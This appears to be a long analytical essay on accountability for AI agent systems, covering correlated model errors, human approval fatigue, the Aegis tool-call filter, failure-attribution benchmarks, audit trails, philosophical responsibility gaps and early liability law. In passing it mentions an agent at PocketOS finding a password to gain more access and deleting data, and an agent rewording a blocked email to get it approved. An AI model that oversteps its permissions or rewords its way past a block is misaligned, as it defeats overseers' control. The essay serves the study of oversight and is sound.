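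In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got an exam question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

The study also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and concludes that the models collectively have the answer but voting can't recover it. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because if each question has four options, 15 models guessing at random would include a correct answer on 98.7% of questions.

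Forecasting errors show a similar overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. Earlier research found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. If the models' errors are equally large, averaging three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 reduces the typical error by only about 8%. With a correlation of 0.2, the reduction would be about 32%. Some of the overlap may come from chance in how events turned out. If two forecasters rightly give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both miss by the same amount.

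Exam questions have a similar complication, since almost everybody may choose the same wrong option. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair of models with an expected level of agreement. It uses all the other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question coincide. If two models are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, both will be wrong in about 11% of the cases where at least one is. If two wrong answers coincide 60% of the time, the pair would be expected to give the same wrong answer in about 7% of those cases. Only agreement above that level suggests that the two models have something particular in common.

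In all four studies, models answered questions or made forecasts rather than reviewing another model's work. A checker may notice a flaw in a written argument even if it would have made the same mistake itself, but it will probably approve a wrong option that it would also have chosen. This also limits an orchestrator that reviews sub-agents running on its own model. The Colombian study recommends better individual models or "grounding", which means giving models reliable sources to work from. Singh and Pawar's results support grounding, because their program with reference data caught more wrong figures than GPT-4o did without the sources.

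### Whether a person will notice

Asking a person to approve each action demands their attention. Tomašev and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people who receive constant requests, many of them false alarms, start to approve them without proper checks. They also point out that errors are harder to spot when people have to verify a long record of an agent's reasoning and switch between tasks to do it.

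A filter can reduce the number of requests. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Aegis, which intercepts each tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. In a test on 500 harmless calls, such as database queries and file reads, Aegis wrongly flagged six (1.2%).

Holding 1.2% of harmless calls is a low rate, but harmful calls may be much rarer. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 calls, one of which would do serious damage, and the filter holds that call along with 1.2% of the others. The reviewer gets about 121 requests instead of 10,000, but 120 of them are harmless, so a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right more than 99% of the time. The filter may also miss the harmful call. Nian and colleagues tested its ability to block harm only on deliberate attacks, so the results don't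 show how many mistakes it would catch.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest interrupting people less for routine tasks and demanding more of them when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. A reviewer might then have to write down a reason for approving, or list the ways the action could go wrong. They also warn that if agents do all the routine work, the people who oversee them will over time lose the practice they need to judge difficult cases. One proposed remedy is to give people some of the routine work even when an agent could do it more cheaply.

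These arguments are sensible, but they are not measurements. The incidents in the previous section also suggest that inattention is only part of the problem. An alert person could still have approved the deletions at PocketOS, where the request would have been unclear, and in *Agents of Chaos*, where the request went to the wrong person.

A deployer could test how well its reviewers catch bad requests by mixing known bad ones into the normal stream, with the actions disabled. If reviewers caught 90% of them at ten requests an hour and 50% at a hundred, the deployer could use those results to decide how many requests to send. It should also vary what each request shows, since a clearer description may help more than a lighter workload.

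### Limits that work without spotting the error

Narrow permissions and reversible actions limit the damage from a mistake without requiring anyone to predict or recognise it. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file on one task in 1,000. If it can reach all of a company's files, such a mistake might cost $50,000 on average, or $50 per task. If it can reach only one project, the average mistake might cost $2,000, or $2 per task. If people also notice and undo 90% of these deletions, the cost falls to 20 cents per task, even though the agent makes mistakes just as often.

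Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent pass on only the permissions a subtask needs, which is not the default in Claude Code. They would also limit permissions by operation, so that an agent could, for example, read certain rows of a database but not change them. High-risk permissions would expire when the task ends. A separate rule would restrict which permissions an agent could give to others, because an agent that uses a tool well may be a poor judge of who else should have it.

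These limits don't help if the task requires the dangerous permission. The payment agent in the refund example must be able to send money, but a deployer could still limit it to one payment per refund number or set a maximum amount per customer. Limiting permissions also fails if the agent can find a password that gives it more access, as an agent did at PocketOS.

Narrow permissions can be inconvenient too. An agent that lacks a permission halfway through a task has to stop and ask, which adds to the approval requests, and somebody has to keep the permissions up to date. An agent with too few tools may also resort to a more drastic action, as the email agent in *Agents of Chaos* did.

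Deleting a file is easier to undo than sending an email. Tomašev and colleagues would base the response to a failed subtask on whether it is reversible. The system can automatically give a reversible subtask to another agent, but it should stop or call a person if the subtask is irreversible and important. A delay before permanent deletion, like the trading pause in 2010, gives people time to act before they understand what has gone wrong. The delay requires extra storage and is a nuisance when someone needs the data gone immediately.

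Checking permissions seems to add little delay. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so a thousand checks would add less time than many single responses take. The demand on people's time is probably greater. Tomašev and colleagues fear that agents competing on price will skip costly checks, and that poorer users will get the less reliable service. They therefore want compulsory minimum checks for tasks such as financial transactions.

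### Finding the step that went wrong

After a failure, somebody has to find its cause in a record that may contain more than a hundred steps. Researchers call this *failure attribution*. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of it called Who&When, with 184 records of failed runs. One hand-crafted team of agents produced 58 of the records, and 126 teams assembled by an algorithm produced the rest.

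The aim is to name the agent and the step responsible for the "decisive error". This is the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, with later steps allowed to adjust. Three experts made these judgments by reading the records. They spent about 84 hours, nearly half an hour per record, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their initial answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of having GPT-4o find the error: reading the whole record at once, going through the steps in order until it found a mistake, and repeatedly choosing which half of the record contained the error. Reading the whole record was best for naming the agent responsible, with 53.5% correct, but it identified the right step only about 9% of the time. Going step by step was best for naming the step, though only 14.2% of its answers were correct, and it identified the right agent about 32%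 of the time.

On the longest records, which had 93 to 130 steps, all three methods named the right step close to 0% of the time. They were better at finding patterns across many runs. For the hand-crafted team, all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of failures. A developer might therefore learn which agent to improve without knowing what went wrong in any particular run.

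By October 2026, newer methods had raised the scores considerably. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the method does not have the correct solution to the original task.

| Method | Agent, hand-crafted team | Step, hand-crafted team | Agent, other teams | Step, other teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Whole record, GPT-4o | 53.4 | 3.5 | 51.1 | 13.5 |
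| Whole record, Jev | 50.0 | 24.1 | 64.3 | 50.0 |
| EMFA, GPT-4o | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| BLADE, Jev | 58.6 | 31.0 | 66.7 | 54.0 |

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMFA, which starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and works backwards through the information each step used. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. It selects up to four suspects from these searches, and a model judges whether repairing each one would have made the run succeed. On the hand-crafted team's records, EMFA beat the previous best step accuracy by 3.45 percentage points, or only two of the 58 records.

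*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) concentrates on hand-offs between agents. In one example, a program correctly identifies Braintree and Honolulu as the birthplaces of US presidents that are furthest apart. The next agent misreads Braintree as Quincy, and the wrong pair ends up in the final answer. Tracing the answer back to the program would identify its source but not the error, because the program was right. BLADE therefore checks whether each agent used its source faithfully, introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one.

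Guo and colleagues tested a plain map of who used what, with and without these checks, on four sets of records. The checks improved step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points. The choice of model seems to matter far more. Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers, reached 50.0% step accuracy on the algorithm-assembled teams when it was simply given the whole record, compared with 13.5% for GPT-4o in the original study.

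### Why some scores are above 90%

Scores are much higher on a newer test, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the test's creators took successful runs, inserted an error into each and kept only those that then failed. This produced 12,326 failures in which the decisive step was known rather than guessed.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a fairly simple program on such failures. It compares the words and word fragments in each step and learns which ones tend to mark the decisive error. It identified the right step in 90.9% of the 6,257 text-only runs. On TraceElephant, a set of 218 naturally occurring failures, the same method was right 27.1% of the time, which was still better than the two other trained methods they tested.

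Some of that gap comes from the length of the runs. Those with inserted errors average about six steps, while those in TraceElephant average about 27. The program also had far fewer natural failures to learn from. Inserted errors may also be easier to recognise if their wording differs from that of the surrounding steps.

Guo and colleagues found a more direct clue in the Who&When Pro runs from Magentic-One, the system that also produced the hand-crafted records in Who&When. In 636 of the 811 runs, the altered step could be identified from a log of the orchestrator's instructions. They removed this log before testing BLADE, which still identified the right step in 80.9% of those runs, compared with 31.0% of Magentic-One's natural failures. Its accuracy was 56.1% on inserted-error runs with more than seven agent steps, so length again explains part of the difference.

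The natural failures better indicate what an investigator can expect. Current methods can help an investigator decide where to start reading, but they identify the wrong step too often to settle a dispute.

Even perfect scores would not cover some unintended outcomes. In the refund example, neither agent made a mistake, so there is no decisive error to find. Anyone who applied the "earliest" rule would blame whichever agent acted first. To find the real cause, they would have to compare the two agents' timetables.

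### Tracing an action back to a person

Attributing a failure starts with a record, which may be incomplete. Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how well a record connects an action to the person who asked for it. *Attribution completeness* is the share of relevant actions for which an auditor can trace the whole chain from the action to that person. *Attribution chain depth* is the average number of parties the auditor can identify, counting from whoever carried out the action to the first gap in the record.

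Suppose a shop manager asks an orchestrator to deal with some complaints. The orchestrator hands the refunds to a refund agent, which hands the payments to a payment agent. There are three hand-offs and four parties. The shop later audits ten payments:

| Parties in the record | Number of payments | Parties recovered per payment |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 6 | 4 |
| Payment agent and refund agent | 3 | 2 |
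| Payment agent and manager only | 1 | 1 |

Completeness is 60%, because six of the ten chains lead all the way back to the manager. The average depth is 3.1 parties out of four. In the last row, the manager's name doesn't count, because nothing in the record connects the manager to the payment. If all ten chains had left out only the manager, the average depth would be almost the same, at 3.0, but completeness would be zero.

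Longer delegation chains are much less likely to be recorded in full. If a system records each hand-off 90% of the time, independently, it will record every hand-off in 73% of chains with three hand-offs and 35% of chains with ten. Aegis currently records the program that carried out an action and some details of the session, but not the full chain of delegation behind the action.

A complete delegation chain can still leave out the cause. In the refund example, the ledger agent never delegates to the payment agent, so it doesn't appear in the payment's chain. Nian and colleagues recognise that when several parts of a system produce a result together, an auditor needs a map of everything that influenced the action. Such a map is much harder to record than a list of who delegated to whom.

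Missing details, including failed attempts, can matter as much as missing parties. Suppose the shop requires a person's approval for refunds above $100. If the record has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell from it whether a $400 refund broke the rule. Or suppose an agent's email is blocked, and the agent changes the wording and gets approval. A record of only the final email would make this look like a routine success.

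Nian and colleagues also tested a fallback for when records are missing. It hides a statistical pattern in each agent's text to identify which agent wrote it. In teams of four to six agents, the method matched 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. It works only if a developer sets it up in advance, and it can't restore details that nobody recorded. More generally, their evidence comes from tools they built themselves, and they have not yet fully audited a deployed system. Detailed records also create a privacy problem because they may contain customers' personal data.

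Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, argues that agents are harder to audit than older automated systems. The paper compares systems on six kinds of evidence, such as the logic behind a decision and the time it was made. Solozobov judges that a system of fixed rules can fully supply five of the six, while a system of agents can fully supply none because the decision is spread across several agents. This is one researcher's analysis, not a measurement. Good evidence about a decision also doesn't make the decision good. Robodebt's decisions were bad even though anyone could reconstruct the division by 26 behind them.

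### Two untested proposals

Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" to stop accountability from fading as a delegation chain grows. At each firebreak, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority.

Suppose a manager's assistant agent asks a travel company's agent to book a hotel room with free cancellation, and the travel company's agent wants to pass the job to a separate booking service. If the travel company's agent accepts liability and the service books a room that can't be cancelled, the travel company compensates the manager and can then try to recover the money from the service. If the travel company's agent stops instead, the manager can decide whether to involve another company and can repeat the cancellation condition. Stopping could therefore also restore instructions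 lost in an earlier hand-off.

The proposal is untested and has obvious difficulties. An agent has no money of its own, so a company has to guarantee its promises. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that whoever accepts a task should deposit money beforehand, but a deposit large enough to cover a serious loss might make cheap tasks uneconomic. Frequent stops would also produce the approval fatigue they warn about, so the firebreaks would probably have to be rare, perhaps used only before irreversible actions or when a task moves to another company.

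The second proposal, from Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, helps an organisation work out which safeguards it can put in place by itself. It sorts systems into three tiers by the rules that all the interacting agents can be assumed to share. The last column applies the tiers to the refund example.

| Tier | Who governs the agents | What the shop can do about repeated refunds |
|---|---|---|
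| Singular governance | One organisation governs all of them | Change either agent's timetable |
| Federated governance | Several organisations agree on shared rules | Change its own agent and seek a shared rule on confirmations |
| Open environment | No central authority | Change its own agent or stop dealing with the other one |

Reid and colleagues intend deployers to identify their tier before deciding whether to use a system. In an open environment, many useful controls depend on public infrastructure or collective action, so a careful company may still face risks it can't reduce. The tiers also help policymakers identify risks that no existing organisation can control.

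This framework is also untested. It seems useful as a checklist, but an organisation can have less control than its tier suggests, because the tiers describe relations between agents and not between a company and its other suppliers. PocketOS had a single agent working on its code, yet only Railway could have delayed the deletion or recovered the backups.

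## Arguments about who is responsible

An investigator who has traced an outcome to a particular step still has to decide whether anybody deserves blame for it. That question is separate from legal liability, because a court can order a company to pay for harm that was nobody's fault. Philosophers disagree about the answer, partly because they use the word "responsible" in several senses.

### Matthias's argument for a gap

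The best-known argument comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias starts with how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines and other objects. Someone who burns a house down while using a candle is normally responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. People know what a candle usually does, and this knowledge gives them control over it.

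Sometimes nobody is responsible. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars. A sandstorm hides the ground, radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks that nobody is to blame and that society simply bears the loss. Machines that learn, he argues, will make such cases much more common. The argument has three premises:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives.
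2. Nobody has this control over what a learning machine does, because the machine changes its own rules while people are using it.
3. The machine itself is not responsible. (Matthias leaves this premise unstated.)

Matthias argues that nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does. One of his examples is a lift in an office tower that learns the building's traffic patterns. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. The lift need not be defective either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. The manufacturer can't remove them all without stopping the learning.

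The argument does not fit the refund example as it stands. Neither agent learned anything, and their fixed rules made the repeated payments foreseeable. It would fit better if the payment agent had settled on its 60-second retry interval by trial and error, because fewer refunds then went missing. No person would have chosen the interval. Agents built on language models fall somewhere in between. The model usually stays fixed while the agent works, but what it does depends on everything it reads, which nobody can fully predict.

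### Control over the act or over the release

Peter Königs disputes the premise about control in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (Königs, 2022). He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to identify or reduce the risks. She can't predict or control its movements, and it injures some bystanders. Königs thinks she is plainly responsible because she controlled the decision to send the vehicle out.

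In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) generalise this point and conclude that there are no responsibility gaps, because either the harm is blameless, like many accidents, or the blame falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators.

Matthias partly anticipates the objection. He accepts in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a risky lift without a proper warning, but distinguishes this from responsibility for what the lift did on a particular day. The distinction seems unimportant when the manufacturer was careless, since an injured person can still blame somebody. It matters more when everyone was careful, so the objection limits the gap to those cases but does not quite remove it.

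Königs argues that defenders of a responsibility gap would have to describe conduct that deserves blame when an ordinary machine causes harm, but not when an autonomous one does. Carelessness and malice deserve blame in both cases, and he finds that nobody has clearly specified any conduct that fits the description. He doesn't deny that gaps might exist, but he doubts that they would do much harm, because the threat of blame, punishment and claims for compensation would still give people reasons to take care.

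In *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Champagne replies to Königs that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute is mostly about words, since Königs himself says that if a gap is problematic by definition, his claim becomes that gaps do not exist.

A more serious difficulty is that people may not agree on what counts as careless. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, raise this objection to the philosophers Simpson and Müller, who compare AI failures with a bridge collapse that nobody could reasonably have prevented. Engineers have long-standing standards for building bridges, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that whether anyone can set similar standards for AI is the point in dispute.

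Their reply also weakens Königs's argument, which depends on being able to recognise carelessness. In the original refund example, a single test before launch had a 20% chance of missing the fault. People would disagree about whether running only one test was negligent or normal for a small shop. Until a standard is accepted, it may be unclear whether anyone was at fault, even if everybody agrees on the facts.

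### Foreseeing errors in general

The premise that nobody has control over a learning machine is also open to challenge, because people who can't predict a particular error can often predict how often such errors will occur. Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge, saying that even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, any one of them could still make an error.

That is true, but a company that knows the figure and installs the lifts anyway has foreseen and accepted the remaining errors. It can be held responsible for running that risk, even if not for the exact moment when a lift fails to arrive.

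Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that when an agent deletes a live system, the deletion results from permissions a person defined, training a person designed and a deployment a person authorised. They think that calling the agent "autonomous" hides these decisions. Engineers use the word for a system that runs without step-by-step instructions, but in moral philosophy it means able to govern oneself by principles. Their argument shows that people contributed to the deletion, but not that any of them could have foreseen it, and Matthias's argument depends on foresight.

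In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that the gap exists. He treats moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can include new technologies. For instance, people could correct a harmful agent or take away its permissions. The shop could do this to its payment agent, but that looks like a repair, and it is hard to see what blaming the agent would add.

Others accept that gaps exist and ask what to do about them. Nyholm and Lang, writing about medical AI, propose that the people involved voluntarily take on some responsibility for harm they are not strictly to blame for. The payment team might do so for an extra $320, but people would probably be less willing after a loss of millions. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, thinks some gaps are welcome, because a machine can relieve people of choices where every option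 is wrong in some way. The refund example involves no such choice, since one payment of $80 would have suited everybody.

Matthias has since emphasised corporate power, telling The Irish Times in 2023 that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and the rich, who can afford to ignore the rules. If he is right, part of the problem is that some of those responsible can avoid the consequences, which is different from nobody being responsible.

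### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think much of this debate is too narrow because it is almost entirely about blame. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility that AI can weaken. The last column applies them to the refund example.

| Kind of gap | What is missing | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Possible, if neither team could have known the other's timetable |
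| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain what was done and why | A support worker can't tell the customer why five payments arrived |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | Does not arise, because a shop is not a public body |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm, and are able and motivated to fulfil it | Neither team thought that comparing the timetables was its job |

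The four gaps don't always occur together. An engineer with both agents' logs could explain the five payments within minutes. That would close the gap in moral accountability, but there might still be nobody to blame. A scheme like Robodebt would also raise the question of public accountability.

The gap in active responsibility seems the most important here, because the shop could have closed it before any money was lost, just by giving someone the job of checking how the two agents worked together. This is true whether or not the agents could learn. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that learning machines did not create the culpability gap, since bureaucracies and companies can produce one without any AI.

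### The problem of many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described an older difficulty in assigning responsibility, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected both blaming whoever held the highest post and blaming the whole group equally. He argued for judging each official by what that person did and knew.

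In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. She listed it as one of four barriers to accountability, all of which can arise with software that does not learn. The others were treating software bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software while disclaiming liability for it.

AI can increase the number of parties who contribute to an outcome. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a self-driving car that involves a driver, a car maker, two software companies, other drivers whose data helped to train the system, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. The deletion at PocketOS involved four companies, although only one agent was at work.

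Thompson's approach works reasonably well on the refund example. The payment team set no limit on retries, the ledger team did not ask who was waiting for its confirmations, and the bank did not check for repeated refund numbers. Each oversight was small. If the shop had handled 10,000 such refunds before anyone noticed, it would have overpaid by about $1.6 million, but the oversights would have been no worse. People who expect the blame to match the loss will feel that some blame is missing, even after everyone has accepted a fair share.

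### Nobody responsible, or too many people

Medsker and Virmani write that when an agentic system fails, the failure is "everyone's and no one's". This phrase combines two different situations: a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible, and diffusion of responsibility, in which several parties are responsible and each can blame the others.

In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) adapt a principle from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. In their version, an agent, which can be a person, a company or a program, is responsible for a bad outcome if it could have taken an action that guaranteed a different outcome, no matter what the other agents did.

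One of their examples is a team of three salsa dancers: Ann, Bob and Charles. Each owns a red, a white and a blue costume. At the opening ceremony, a woman and a man from the team must appear in the same colour. Ann wears red, Bob white and Charles blue, so the judges disqualify them. Who is responsible depends on the order in which they chose:

| Order of choice | Who could have guaranteed a match | Result |
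|---|---|---|
| All at once | Nobody | Gap |
| Ann, Bob, Charles | Bob and Charles | Diffusion |
| Bob, Charles, Ann | Ann | One responsible person |

If they choose at the same time, Ann would have matched Bob by wearing white, but she could not have guaranteed a match. If she chooses first, Bob sees her red costume and can match it, and so can Charles. If she chooses last, only she can produce a match, because the rules require a woman and a man.

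Changing the order of decisions does not always help. In many US states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If both refuse and the prisoner later turns out to be innocent, neither alone could have prevented the execution. By this definition, there is a responsibility gap whichever of them decides first. Changing the order also cannot remove diffusion of responsibility that exists when everyone acts at once.

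The refund example is a case of diffusion. Suppose the bank either checks refund numbers or doesn't, the payment team retries after either one minute or six, and the ledger team confirms payments either at once or every five minutes. The shop overpays in only one of the eight combinations. Each of the three could have guaranteed a single payment by choosing differently, so all three are responsible.

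However, this definition doesn't account for what people know. The payment team had no reason to choose six minutes unless it knew about the five-minute batches. If responsibility also requires knowing that an action would work, the payment team is not responsible, but the bank still is, because rejecting repeated refund numbers works whatever the two timetables are. Yet the bank may never have agreed to check refund numbers. The definition identifies who could have prevented the outcome, but showing who had a duty to do so takes a further argument.

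The distinction still matters in practice because the remedies differ. To close a responsibility gap, a deployer has to give somebody the power to prevent the outcome. When responsibility is diffused, several parties already have that power, and the deployer has to give one of them a clear duty to use it.

Checking a large system for gaps is difficult. A system has no gaps only if, for every way things can go wrong, some agent had an action that would have prevented it whatever later agents did. With 20 agents and two options each, there are about a million combinations to consider, and with 100 agents about 10³⁰. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking for gaps and checking for diffusion both belong to classes of problems for which computer scientists expect no efficient general method. Oddly, ruling out both together belongs to an easier class than ruling out gaps alone.

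A simple way to avoid a gap in responsibility is to give one person a veto over the final action. That person could always have prevented the outcome, so somebody is always responsible. Many organisations do something like this by appointing a human owner for each AI agent.

### Blame that lands on the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned in 2019 that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can become a *moral crumple zone*. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator can absorb the blame, even if they had little control, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her examples include the accident at Three Mile Island.

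SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) applies the idea to current advice on AI agents. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group published the views of 29 experts, 72% of whom agreed that governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. The accompanying article recommends naming a human who is accountable for every decision. It also recommends governing the whole system, including the developer and the company that deploys it. SmarterArticles points out that a company may only name someone, because that is far easier than sharing responsibility across a whole system.

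For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people in the United States who regularly used AI or other automated decision systems at work. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. Each interview lasted about an hour and a half, and the workers demonstrated the systems they used.

Lee and colleagues found AI in three roles. Doctors used it as an *assistant* and kept the final decision. In management, it acted as a *manager*, because people followed its schedules or recommendations unless they could justify doing something else. In finance, it acted as an *arbiter* that approved or refused loans, and a bank employee had to explain the decision to the customer. One banker said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it".

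The bank employees often lacked the information to do this. One loan officer described two people in very similar situations. The system approved one and refused the other, and the officer could only apologise. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt because of medical costs or natural disasters, but the system gave the managers little opportunity to record such circumstances or change the result. Lee and colleagues call this an *accountability-authority asymmetry*, in which workers answer for decisions they no longer make.

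The study supports only part of Elish's claim. It shows that workers have to explain decisions they did not make, which is a problem of moral accountability, but it doesn't show that employers punished or blamed them when a decision caused harm. The sample is also small, and each arrangement was studied in only one sector, so the differences might reflect banking or medicine as much as the role of the AI. SmarterArticles describes a larger field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, which also found that employers expected workers to justify the AI's decisions.

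The refund example shows how a veto could create a crumple zone. Suppose the shop names a clerk as the owner of its refund system and gives the clerk a button that pauses any payment. Each payment appears on the clerk's screen as $80 owed to a real customer, so the clerk has no reason to pause it. When auditors find the loss, the clerk is responsible by Jiang and Naumov's definition, because pressing the button would have prevented it. But the clerk did not know about the timetables and could not have changed them.

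The clerk would deserve some blame if the screen had displayed "fifth payment for this refund" and they had let the payment through. Being the person nearest to a failure therefore neither proves fault nor excuses it. A company that appoints an owner for an AI process should be able to say what that person can see, what they can stop, and how much time they have to stop it.

### Whether a group can answer for itself

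The philosopher Christian List argues in *Group Responsibility* (2019) that certain organised groups can be responsible for what they do, and that this is not just the sum of their members' responsibility. He and Philip Pettit developed the underlying theory in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. If they are right, a company may be responsible for a harm even if none of its employees did anything seriously wrong.

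Not every group is an agent. In an October interview, List said that an agent must represent its surroundings in some way, have goals, and be able to act on its surroundings to pursue them (Franklin and Rachman, *Q&A*, 2026). A company can meet all three conditions, but a crowd moving through a public space does not.

Being responsible takes more than being an agent. List and Pettit consider a group responsible only if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes.

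A delegation chain might look like a group agent, since its members divide a task and work towards a result. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) offers a test for this. It treats a group as a collective agent if people can predict the group's behaviour by assuming that it rationally pursues a goal. The predictions must also hold when something changes, such as the members' preferences or the way the environment works.

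The researchers tried the test on five simulated countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. When the median vote decided, this method's error was 89% smaller than the error from assuming nothing would change. When one randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the method did 9% worse than that assumption. Whether a group behaves like an agent can therefore depend on how it combines its members' choices.

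A group can also pursue a goal that none of its members has. Some learning programs combine an *actor*, which chooses actions, with a *critic*, which predicts how much reward each action will earn. The actor is trained to choose actions with high predictions, and the critic is trained to predict accurately. Together they pursue the reward, though neither does so alone. If the source of the reward changes, the critic's predictions change and the actor's choices follow.

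Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, a group is not an agent in any meaningful sense if its members keep the same policies whatever the others' policies are and however the environment works. In the refund example, each of the two agents keeps to its own timetable whatever the other does. Together they produced overpayments, but they were not pursuing them, since the payment agent would not look for another way to pay five times if the ledger agent started confirming payments immediately.

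An orchestrator with several sub-agents comes closer to being a group agent. It has a written description of its task, a goal from its principal and tools, and it can give a job to another sub-agent if the first one fails. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using their test on teams of language models but have not yet done so. One difficulty will be deciding what counts as a change of policy, because an unchanged model may act differently after reading about another agent's rules.

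Even a team that passed this test might not be able to answer for a harm. Its agents may write sensibly about right and wrong, but people decide what it may do and can switch it off. It also has nothing to lose. In the interview, List pointed out that a court can take a corporation's assets, but that it is unclear how to sanction an AI system. He argued in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers build them to function as moral agents or if an arrangement transfers liability to somebody else.

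*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that society could give some AI agents a status of their own without first settling whether they are moral agents. It compares such an agent to a ship, which a court can seize and sell under maritime law to pay for the harm it has caused, because the owner may be abroad or hard to identify. The paper focuses on agents without owners, such as a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner has died.

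The refund agents have owners, so this status would add little. The shop, as a company, is a much better candidate for a group agent than its software, because it can understand what went wrong, change its rules and bear the loss. If the shop runs both agents itself, then under List's theory it is plausibly responsible for failing to check how they would work together, even if neither team deserves much blame. The theory helps less if an outside supplier runs the ledger. The shop and the supplier may each be a group agent, but together they have no common goals or way of making decisions, so the problem of many hands returns with companies in place of people.

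## How the law assigns liability

In civil law, which settles disputes between private parties, courts mainly decide who should bear a loss. If a court does nothing, the victim bears it. Intention therefore matters much less than in criminal law, where the state punishes people. A civil claimant also only has to show that their version is more likely than not, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

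Most serious crimes require a guilty mind, such as an intention to cause harm or recklessness about a known risk. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers a user who gives an agent a lawful goal, which the agent pursues by committing a crime. The user did not intend the crime, and the agent has neither legal personhood nor a guilty mind in the legal sense. A prosecutor might still succeed if the user had seen the agent do this before and carried on. Regulatory offences, such as selling unsafe food, often need no guilty mind. But if an unintended outcome leads to legal action, it is mostly a civil claim.

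### A chatbot's mistake about a fare

The best-known civil case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid full fare for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the reduction.

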